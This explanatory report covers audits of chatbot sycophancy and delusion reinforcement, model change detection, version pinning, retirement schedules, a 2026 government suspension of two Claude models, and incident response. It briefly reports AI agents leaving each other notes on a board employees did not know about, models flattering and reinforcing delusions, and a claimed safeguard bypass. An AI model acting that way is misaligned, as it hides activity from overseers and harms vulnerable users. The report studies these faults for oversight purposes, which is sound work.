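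A provider also has to consider how often the fault would occur without the patch. If it would appear in 2% of a billion replies and the patch fails in 5% of those cases, the result is again a million breaches. That many careless replies to people in distress would be a serious failure, though the same number of stray mentions of goblins would do little harm.

Tests before release can easily miss failures this rare. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the provider can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A patch with a perfect score on 499 conflicts, the number McCauley and colleagues used, could still have a failure rate of 0.6%, or six million breaches in a billion similar conflicts.

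## Outside tests of live chatbots before and after changes

Most experiments in the last two sections used system prompts the researchers had written, or no system prompt. But a real fix reaches people through an app whose prompt, router and filters outsiders mostly can't see. Outside auditors have therefore sent the same questions to a live product on different dates, or to the app and the API at the same time, and compared the answers.

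### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to someone drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They adapted Spiral-Bench, a test Sam Paech released in summer 2025. In it, the open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" and talks with the tested model for 20 turns.

The Princeton team used 14 opening messages. In one, a user who has slept for two hours reports that elevators stop on whatever floor the user thinks of. Each message started four conversations, with two models each tested on the ChatGPT website and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. On the website, research assistants copied every message by hand and used temporary chats so that earlier conversations could not affect later ones.

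Two assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). Graders gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. For each model and route,

score = total strength of all instances / (14 conversations × 20 replies).

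The table shows the averages of the two human graders' scores.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behavior | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behavior | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

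In the chat interface, GPT-5 scored less than a third as high as GPT-4o on negative behavior, but still about half as high on sycophancy. Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5's sycophancy score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. But the score also depends on how strong the behavior is, so 0.78 could mean a mild compliment in 78% of replies or strong flattery in 26%.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in chat, and it suggested outside help about 40 times less. With only 14 conversations per column, the standard error of the difference in negative behavior is about 2.0 points, so the 5.3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's 0.3-point gap could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.8 points.

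The two human graders often disagreed about individual replies. Their scores for particular behaviors had a correlation of only 0.41, and the correlation for sycophancy was 0.21. But the main comparisons came out the same with either human grader or GPT-5 as the judge, so the disagreement affects the exact scores more than the ranking.

The choice of simulated user may matter more. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Paech's original test, scoring below GPT-4o. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that the same model did quite well with different simulated users. A provider could therefore fix how a model treats one kind of vulnerable person but not another.

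### Fixes that reach only the app

OpenAI's documentation describes the two API endpoints in the audit as the models used in ChatGPT, but companies that built products on the GPT-4o endpoint did not get whatever made the model safer in the app. The added protection roughly halved the reinforcement of delusions. It may not have reduced sycophancy, since the small difference between the app and the API could be due to chance.

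GPT-4o began much worse through the API than in chat, but after turn 15 the two had similar levels of escalation and delusion reinforcement. One assistant noted that GPT-4o in chat calmed the user for the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. This resembles the drift that Canaverde and colleagues measured in long conversations. A router that sent some early messages to a safer model and then switched back could produce the same pattern.

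The audit cannot separate these explanations because the two routes may differ in several ways at once. Kirgis and colleagues list the system prompt, further training, tools, safety filters, routing and the numerical precision of the weights. To attribute the gap to one layer, outsiders would have to change that layer while holding the others fixed, which they cannot do in ChatGPT.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow down the cause in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same benchmark questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chatbot interface, running each question five times on each. Their software submitted matching questions within seconds of each other, so an update between the two tests could not explain a difference.

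On average, the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower than the APIs, and their answers were less consistent. The gap was 4.6 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking, about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. One benchmark measured sycophancy with pairs of stories about personal conflicts, where the second story reverses who was at fault. A sycophantic model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API, and the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points worse.

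This is the opposite of the Princeton result for GPT-4o, so neither route is reliably safer. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave seven models psychological questionnaires, also found less hostility through the API.

Wang and colleagues then added publicly circulating copies of the apps' system prompts to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps', but the average absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings did not close the gap either. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that the apps and the API used the same weights. Still, testing a system prompt patch through the API is evidently a poor substitute for testing it in the app.

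### The reversal between August and October

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with Paech's runs of the same 14 openings in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch. The GPT-5 chat endpoint showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, but clearly more positive than negative by October, although its name had not changed.

Different teams ran the two tests, but GPT-4o's API scores stayed about the same, so an update seems a more likely explanation than a difference in procedure. OpenAI says the endpoint uses the GPT-5 version currently in ChatGPT, so the Princeton tests may have used the GPT-5 Instant model that OpenAI retrained to handle users' distress and released on October 3. The paper does not give the exact dates of its October tests.

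If so, the retraining reached API customers who used this endpoint, whereas GPT-4o's protection was only in the app. But most business and coding customers use other GPT-5 endpoints, which the audit did not test.

Unlike OpenAI's report on the October model, the audit gives the remaining level of each bad behavior and includes the rubric and opening messages. In one conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the simulated user to call a crisis line, then kept chatting as the user claimed to be riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital. An automated grader could count the referral as a success and miss how odd the rest of the conversation was.

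### The New York Times test of Grok's old prompts

In 2025, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, reporters did this through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. This method could isolate the effect of a system prompt because it is close to changing *s* while keeping *θ* fixed. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that the newspaper analyzed thousands of responses.

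One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, which permitted "politically incorrect" claims, it associated the left with more violent incidents.

By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But on about a third of the questions, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the answers had moved to the left. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper directly on these shifts. In its summary, The Decoder reports only that answers on social topics still leaned left.

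The test shows that prompt edits can have large effects but don't reliably have the intended ones. If Musk wanted less "woke" answers throughout, the edits failed on roughly 14 of the 41 questions. An instruction to distrust the media or make bold claims does not specify a position on abortion, so the model's answer still depends on what its weights associate with that instruction.

According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the first update after the antisemitic posts of July 8 moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed that shift within days. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on July 8 to two by July 11.

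xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions. Its answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which supports the view that the prompts caused most of the political slant.

The published summaries do not specify which model the reporters used for each prompt, and xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9. If the reporters used a later model throughout, the test measures how that model responds to old prompts, which may differ from what users saw at the time. The public prompts also lacked the instructions that xAI blamed for the worst July posts, so anyone relying on them could not have recreated the full text Grok received.

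Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested several chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

### Other tests over time

Outsiders have looked for such changes since 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice and found that its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). An auditor needs such a baseline to tell a real change from random variation.

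*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how an evaluating model's preferences influence an AI agent that adapts to them. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, eight runs in May 2026 gave an average influence score of 1.18. Eight more runs in June, with the same procedure and version name, all gave exactly zero. The researchers call an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation.

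The conclusion that OpenAI changed the weights seems too strong. The difference between the two batches is very unlikely to be chance, but eight scores of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the experiment, such as software that had stopped reading the evaluator's answers correctly.

In a live app, the information a model finds can change too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Their scores for presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the drift for Gemini and the Claude models had reached 0.46 to 0.62 points. Updates or routing may have contributed, but the chatbots could search the web, so newer articles may explain the changes.

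### Detecting an unannounced change

Repeating a long audit every day would be expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper tests that check only whether a model has changed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method collects two batches of responses and calculates

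*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>|,

where *n* is the number of tokens and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two batches. It then shuffles the responses between the batches many times. If shuffling rarely produces an *S* as large as the real one, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

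In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. At the hosting company Fireworks, for example, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints. But the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

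A later method needs only the reply itself. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the model's internal scores for the tokens are *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, the odds between them are

*P*(token 1) / *P*(token 2) = e<sup>(*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/*T*</sup>,

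where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose an update moves one score ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds barely change, from 1:1 to 1.01:1. At 0.001, they become about 22,000:1, and a reply that used to alternate between two words settles on one.

When a prompt has two equally likely replies, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, which can be mistaken for a change in the model. To avoid this, the researchers used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed that one of these occurred because the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

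*You've Changed* (2025) takes a third approach and compares statistics of generated text that developers can collect from their normal use of a model.

These methods can detect a change without showing whether it was good or bad. A safety fix, a cheaper compressed model and a new type of server may all look alike. The methods also monitor APIs, so they would miss a prompt patch or routing rule that applied only to an app. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could cheat by recognizing unusual test queries and sending them to the model it claims to serve. A test message consisting only of "x" would be fairly easy to recognize.

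### Matching a result to a version

An auditor who finds a fault usually cannot tell which version had it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine companies that offer their own models through an API. None of those that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that an API reply came from the same model as the one in its published safety evaluation. One person scored the companies, and a second checked the evidence.

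Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, identifies each deployed version by a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can later confirm that the same files are running. Without a similar code for chatbots, an audit can become outdated at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that nothing in an old result shows that it has expired, whether the provider has replaced the model or only changed how the model is delivered.

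Contracts can also hinder outside testing. Six of the nine companies had terms that either explicitly restricted benchmarking or banned competing uses so broadly that the ban might cover benchmarking. Terms against automated browsing can prevent outsiders from testing an app at scale.

Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the services. At that pace, the 3,000 trials without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 60 hours, and the provider could change the app before the test was finished.

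## How version pinning and retirement schedules limit recall

ChatGPT users get whatever version OpenAI is running that day, but a business that calls a model through an API can usually choose one version and stay on it. Providers offer fixed versions called snapshots, often with a date in the name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" for the GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. They also offer aliases, names that they can point to a new version at any time. According to Google's release notes for its Gemini API, the alias "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from January 21, 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 19. Developers who used the alias got the new model without changing their code. Developers who write a snapshot's name into their code instead are pinning the version.

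A developer can't always tell from the name alone which kind it is. Anthropic's newer model names, such as "claude-opus-4-8", contain no date. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer with GPT-5 mini in production asked whether OpenAI's retirement notice covered only the dated snapshot or the undated name as well. OpenAI's deprecation list gives December 11, 2026 for both.

### Why developers pin

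Switching to another model can take one line of code, but the application may depend on undocumented behavior of the old model. According to a summary of Microsoft's guidance on the technology site baeke.info (2026), the new model may omit a data field the application needs, call its tools in a different order, or write longer and more hedged summaries. The program keeps running and error rates stay flat, so users notice the changes before monitoring detects them.

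Other incompatibilities cause outright errors. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. Developers often lower the temperature to get more consistent answers. If they move such an application from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and change only the model's name, those requests will fail.

Pinning a version keeps the weights the same, but the servers and software around them can still change. In August 2025, an infrastructure bug at Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 worse without any change of version. More recently, in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Became Dramatically Worse After the Release of Gemini 3.5*, the developer rossanodr complained that a model used in a legal-drafting product had become unusable overnight under the same name. The report is unconfirmed, and the cause could be anything from a server change to a fault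 in the product.

A provider can use the same gap to make repairs by putting a filter around a pinned snapshot or, in OpenAI's case, inserting its own system message. Either might reduce a fault without moving anyone to another version, though a new system message could also disrupt an application that its developer tuned without it.

### A flawed version under an alias and under a pin

Suppose a provider has a good version, A, and releases a new one, B. A week later it discovers that B flatters users.

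| What the application calls | When B comes out | After the provider finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The alias | Switches to B when the provider repoints the alias | Returns to A when the provider points the alias back |
| Version A by name | Stays on A | Stays on A |
| Version B by name | Gets B when the developer chooses it | Keeps B until the developer moves or the provider withdraws B |

Developers who pinned the older version never see a fault introduced in the newer one. They also give the provider a reason to keep the older version running, which makes a rollback easier for everyone else. In early December 2026, a business unhappy with Claude Opus 5.5 could switch to any of five older Opus models that Anthropic still served, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

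Pinned applications also miss good updates. When OpenAI apparently retrained the model behind its GPT-5 chat endpoint in October 2025, developers who used that endpoint got the safer model automatically. A company that pinned the main GPT-5 snapshot of August 7, 2025 can keep running it until December 11, 2026, even if OpenAI has since found problems with it.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 apparently never reached the API. The obvious route was "chatgpt-4o-latest", an alias OpenAI offered to developers who wanted the ChatGPT version. But the update launched only in ChatGPT, and nothing suggests that OpenAI repointed the alias before the rollback. If it had, it could have pointed the alias back just as quickly. Developers could not have pinned the faulty version, because ChatGPT versions did not get their own dated snapshots. The rollback was therefore unusually complete, and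 a similar fault in a dated snapshot would be harder to recall.

### Notice periods

Once developers have pinned a flawed snapshot, the provider can email them to recommend a replacement, or it can retire the snapshot. Providers' published terms set how long a normal retirement takes.

The table draws on the OpenAI and Anthropic pages above, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, lifecycle pages from Google Cloud and Microsoft as they stood in May 2026, and AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon Bedrock. The older terms in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* apply to Bedrock models launched before September 7, 2026.

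| Provider | Notice before retirement | Minimum life | Stated right to withdraw a model early |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None | Yes, for "safety or compliance concerns" |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Tentative dates, usually a year after release | None |
| Google, Gemini API | No fixed period | About a year in the December 2025 list, but Google has since redirected some models much sooner | None |
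| Google Cloud | No fixed period; new access stops a month before retirement | None; most Gemini models were due to last a year or more | None |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days; 30 days for previews | 18 months, or less for some other companies' models | Yes, for "compliance or security issues" |
| AWS Bedrock, newer models | 6 months for most, 45 days for others | A date for each model | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms |
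| AWS Bedrock, older models | Varies | 12 months | None |

The last column covers only what these lifecycle pages state, and a company's general terms of service may give it further rights. Of the two explicit exceptions, OpenAI's could plausibly cover a model that encourages delusions, while Microsoft's refers to compliance and security, so it fits a data leak more clearly than flattery. Neither company defines how serious a problem has to be for its exception to apply.

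The effect of a notice period depends on how soon developers act. Suppose that half of the remaining developers leave a flawed snapshot every *h* days after the announcement, and that the provider switches it off after *N* days. The average application then keeps the flaw for

(*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2<sup>−*N*/*h*</sup>) days.

If *h* is 30, the average is about 32 days with 60 days' notice and 43 days with 180. Tripling the notice period adds only about ten days because most developers have already left by day 60. But if everyone waits for the deadline, the averages are 60 and 180 days. A provider that has found a serious fault can therefore reduce the average considerably by persuading developers to move early, even if it keeps to its normal schedule.

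The notice developers get doesn't always match the policy. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI gave them six months' notice for GPT-5.1. Two weeks later, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which will stop working on January 14, 2027. The safety exception would allow this, but OpenAI gives no reason in its list. Sycophancy is not an obvious explanation, because GPT-4.1 doesn't share GPT-4o's reputation for flattery.

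When a model's maker retires it, copies may also keep running on other companies' cloud services. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service set their own retirement dates. These dates can be earlier than the maker's, as with GPT-4.1 on Azure, which a Microsoft schedule listed for retirement on October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's shutdown. To recall a flawed snapshot everywhere, the maker has to coordinate with every cloud service that runs it.

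### What happens on the last day

Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI let requests to a retired model fail. The errors are disruptive, but they prevent customers from unknowingly using a model that nobody has tested in their products.

Customers of Azure's standard service can move to each new default version as it appears, move only when their current version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case their application stops working when the version retires. The second option offers most of the stability of a pinned version without the outage, but it delays a fix until retirement unless the developer upgrades sooner. Customers with reserved capacity have to upgrade manually.

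Google now often keeps an old model's name working and sends requests for it to a newer model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, lists the most recent cases.

| Name in the developer's code | Released | Redirected | Model that answers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
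| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | Due December 15, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, from that date |

None of these names contains "latest" or "preview", and Google had described the models as generally available. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available under its own name for 56 days, and Google's release notes first mention its deprecation on the day the redirection began. Google gave 29 days' notice for the two Gemini 2.5 models. On September 18, it had written that they were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice, but it deprecated both on November 2.

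The redirection from Gemini 2.5 Pro also changes what developers can send. Google lists stricter checks on function calls, a different setting for reasoning and the removal of temperature controls. Developers also can no longer write the start of the model's reply, a common way to force a particular format. Moving from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon should be easier, since both accept the same requests. But Google warns that Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, so answers may cost more and arrive later, which could cause applications with short time limits to fail.

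Redirection is very effective for recall because Google could move every customer off a flawed model, including those who thought they had pinned it. But if the replacement is flawed, those customers have no older version to return to under the name they were using. They have to find and test another model, which they had pinned a version to avoid.

### An accidental withdrawal

A provider can also cut off a pinned model quickly, as Google did by mistake when a configuration error made its Gemini 2.5 models unavailable to existing customers before their planned October 2026 retirement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, one developer reported using the model for critical workloads, and another said their application was completely offline.

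A Google employee apologized in the thread *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404* and said the company had rolled back the change. Developers were still getting errors, and one got a single valid answer before the failures resumed. The employee then explained that the rollback took about 45 minutes to reach all regions. This suggests that Google can change which models are available worldwide in under an hour. A rollback that requires loading an old model onto new machines could take longer, because that is much more work than changing availability.

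Later posts in the thread came from developers whose new projects could not use Gemini 2.5 at all. That restriction may have been deliberate, since Google Cloud's policy blocks new access to a model before its retirement. Blocking new users from a flawed model is a useful partial recall because it stops the number of affected applications from growing without changing existing ones.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

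When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users had no way to pin the old model in the app. After they complained, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. GPT-4o's API snapshots stayed available throughout.

The final retirement has taken much longer.

| Where people used GPT-4o | End date | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 | Newer GPT-5 models |
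| OpenAI's API, through "chatgpt-4o-latest" | February 17, 2026 | GPT-5.1's chat version |
| Azure's standard service, August 2024 snapshot | March 31, 2026 | GPT-5.1, automatically |
| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 snapshots | January 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna, if the developer moves |
| Azure, customers' fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 snapshot | October 1, 2027 | The customer's choice |

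The process takes more than 19 months from the first date to the last. Some of the remaining applications may be harmless, such as a program that sorts invoices. The dated snapshots also predate the April 2025 update, so they do not contain its fault. But "chatgpt-4o-latest" was probably the endpoint that did worse than the ChatGPT app in the Princeton audit, and it outlasted the app's version by four days. OpenAI had given three months' notice of the endpoint's retirement on November 18, 2025.

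VentureBeat reports that a critic named Terre saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This argument is somewhat persuasive for users who relied on the model emotionally, but it could be used to dismiss any complaint about losing a product. Someone may also prefer GPT-4o because it suits their writing or because they have spent a year learning to use it.

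GPT-4o's return in August 2025 shows that a provider may find it hard to withdraw a model whose faults are part of its appeal. The people who complained wanted the old behavior back, and OpenAI could restore it quickly because GPT-4o was still running. Users would probably have resisted less if OpenAI had recalled a model that had suddenly begun to insult people.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The US government forced a much faster withdrawal. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

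IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, has an update stamped 12:50 a.m. on June 13. If that time is UTC, Anthropic posted it about three and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic suspended the models without its normal 60 days' notice, although its deprecation page has no emergency clause. A provider can evidently withdraw a pinned model within hours, so delays usually come from its promises to customers and its reluctance to break their applications.

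The order used export control law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on a letter that can immediately impose a license requirement on one company. He calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He considers the legal theory plausible but thinks it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

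The two sides disagreed about the fault. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein considered the facts unclear, and both accounts come from parties with a stake in the dispute.

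What customers got instead depended on how they used the models:

- In Anthropic's own products, new sessions used the customer's default model or Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces.
- Requests that named Fable 5 in the API returned errors, so developers had to choose a replacement themselves.
- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5 in its product and moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that the incident lasted almost 19 days.

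Customers could fall back fairly easily because the withdrawn models were only about three days old. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 two weeks before the order and was still serving it, so many customers had presumably been using it a few days earlier. Like Tay and Galactica, Fable 5 had not been available long enough for businesses to depend on it heavily, although Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Falling back would have been much harder if the order had also covered Opus 4.8 and its predecessors.

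The models came back in stages. Tech Policy Press reports that about two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Customers of other companies' cloud services waited a little longer. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks and to work with the government on releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement.

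The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees the order as part of an emerging system of de facto licensing for the most powerful American models. A published retirement date therefore rules out only ordinary retirement before that date. A business that depends on such a model still needs a tested replacement, preferably one that the same order would not remove. Notion chose Opus 4.8, which was not one of the two models the order named.

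### Models that anyone can download

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot roll the model back for people who have already downloaded it. As Rozenshtein points out, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy, whereas the weights of an API-only model stay on the company's servers. After finding a fault, the company can delete the original download, publish corrected weights and ask hosting companies to switch, but it may not know who still has the faulty version. People may also have fine-tuned the model and shared the results under other names, with the fault still in them. A hosting company can redirect its own customers, as Together AI did with a Mistral model, but not people running copies elsewhere. For users, a downloaded model is the most secure form of pinning, because they can keep a version they trust for as long as they like and go back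 to it without asking anybody if the next release is worse.

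## When a quick reversal is enough: theory, company practice and law

A provider that still controls a faulty model has to decide which delay to shorten first. Suppose its service handles *V* exchanges a day, and a fault makes a share *r*<sub>0</sub> of them harmful. After *t*<sub>1</sub> days the provider patches the system prompt, which lowers the share to *r*<sub>1</sub>. It completes the rollback *t*<sub>2</sub> days later. The number of harmful exchanges is

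*H* = *V* (*r*<sub>0</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub>).

The table shows this calculation with invented numbers. The service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1% are harmful before the patch and 0.3% after it. In the base case, the patch takes 3 days and the rollback another 1.5 days.

| Case | Harmful exchanges before the patch | After the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
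| Base case | 3.0 million | 0.45 million | 3.45 million |
| Patch a day sooner | 2.0 million | 0.45 million | 2.45 million |
| Rollback a day quicker | 3.0 million | 0.15 million | 3.15 million |
| No good earlier version, so a repaired one takes 30 days | 3.0 million | 9.0 million | 12.0 million |
| The same, with the repaired version 10 days sooner | 3.0 million | 6.0 million | 9.0 million |

In the base case, each day before the patch adds a million harmful exchanges and each day after it adds 300,000. Detecting the fault a day sooner therefore prevents more than three times as many as finishing the rollback a day sooner. If the patch did nothing, both would prevent the same number. When there is no good version to restore, even an instant patch would prevent only 3 million of the 12 million harmful exchanges, so the provider gains more from speeding up the retraining or improving the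 patch.

The formula also shows how long to spend on a patch. Suppose half a day of testing would produce a better patch that leaves 0.1% of exchanges harmful. If the rollback is 1.5 days away, waiting for the better patch leads to 600,000 harmful exchanges, compared with 450,000 if the rough patch is used at once. If the repair is 30 days away, waiting leads to 3.45 million, compared with 9 million for the rough patch alone. Releasing the rough patch and replacing it half a day later reduces the 30-day total to 3.1 million.

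The restored version may have a milder form of the fault. If 0.1% of its exchanges over 100 days are harmful, that adds 10 million harmful exchanges, almost three times the base case. GPT-4o's restored version was the default for more than three months, so the milder fault could have caused the largest part of the harm, though OpenAI has not published the rates.

OpenAI has a target for part of the detection time. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity in training or internal tests, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

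Response time is counted from when monitoring detects a problem, so responding faster to alerts does not shorten the time a problem goes undetected. For example, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that employees did not know about.

### Preparing a graded response

O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Within execution, they distinguish containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. By these definitions, patching the prompt to suppress a behavior that comes from the model's weights is containment, while deleting a prompt line that caused the misbehavior is remediation.

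The table matches their five kinds of response with the preparation that each needs.

| Response | Example | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or keep only approved customers | Verify identities and list the customers who must keep access |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Exempt users such as emergency services in advance |
| Restrict features | Filter outputs or shorten the text the model can process | Build the filters and find out which applications would break |
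| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications | Write the ban into the terms of use and know what customers are building |
| Shut down | Withdraw one or more versions | Agree on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown, because frequent false alarms would otherwise cut off service for everyone. They also want the plan to specify who can act. One example they draw on is Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop work. In a hypothetical case, the leader of a night-shift security team shuts a model down while the chief executive is asleep.

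A provider that has guaranteed a minimum uptime may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing an exception for extraordinary cases into contracts in advance.

Later work has mostly extended this framework, and there is little sign that companies have fully implemented it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places the same responses within a broader set of overlapping defenses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes AI incident response as fragmented and "sometimes improvised". It calls for rehearsals, tools to automatically restore a known-safe version, and standard playbooks for providers, their business customers and regulators. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) concludes that incidents are detected too late and that response capacity "exists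 on paper only".

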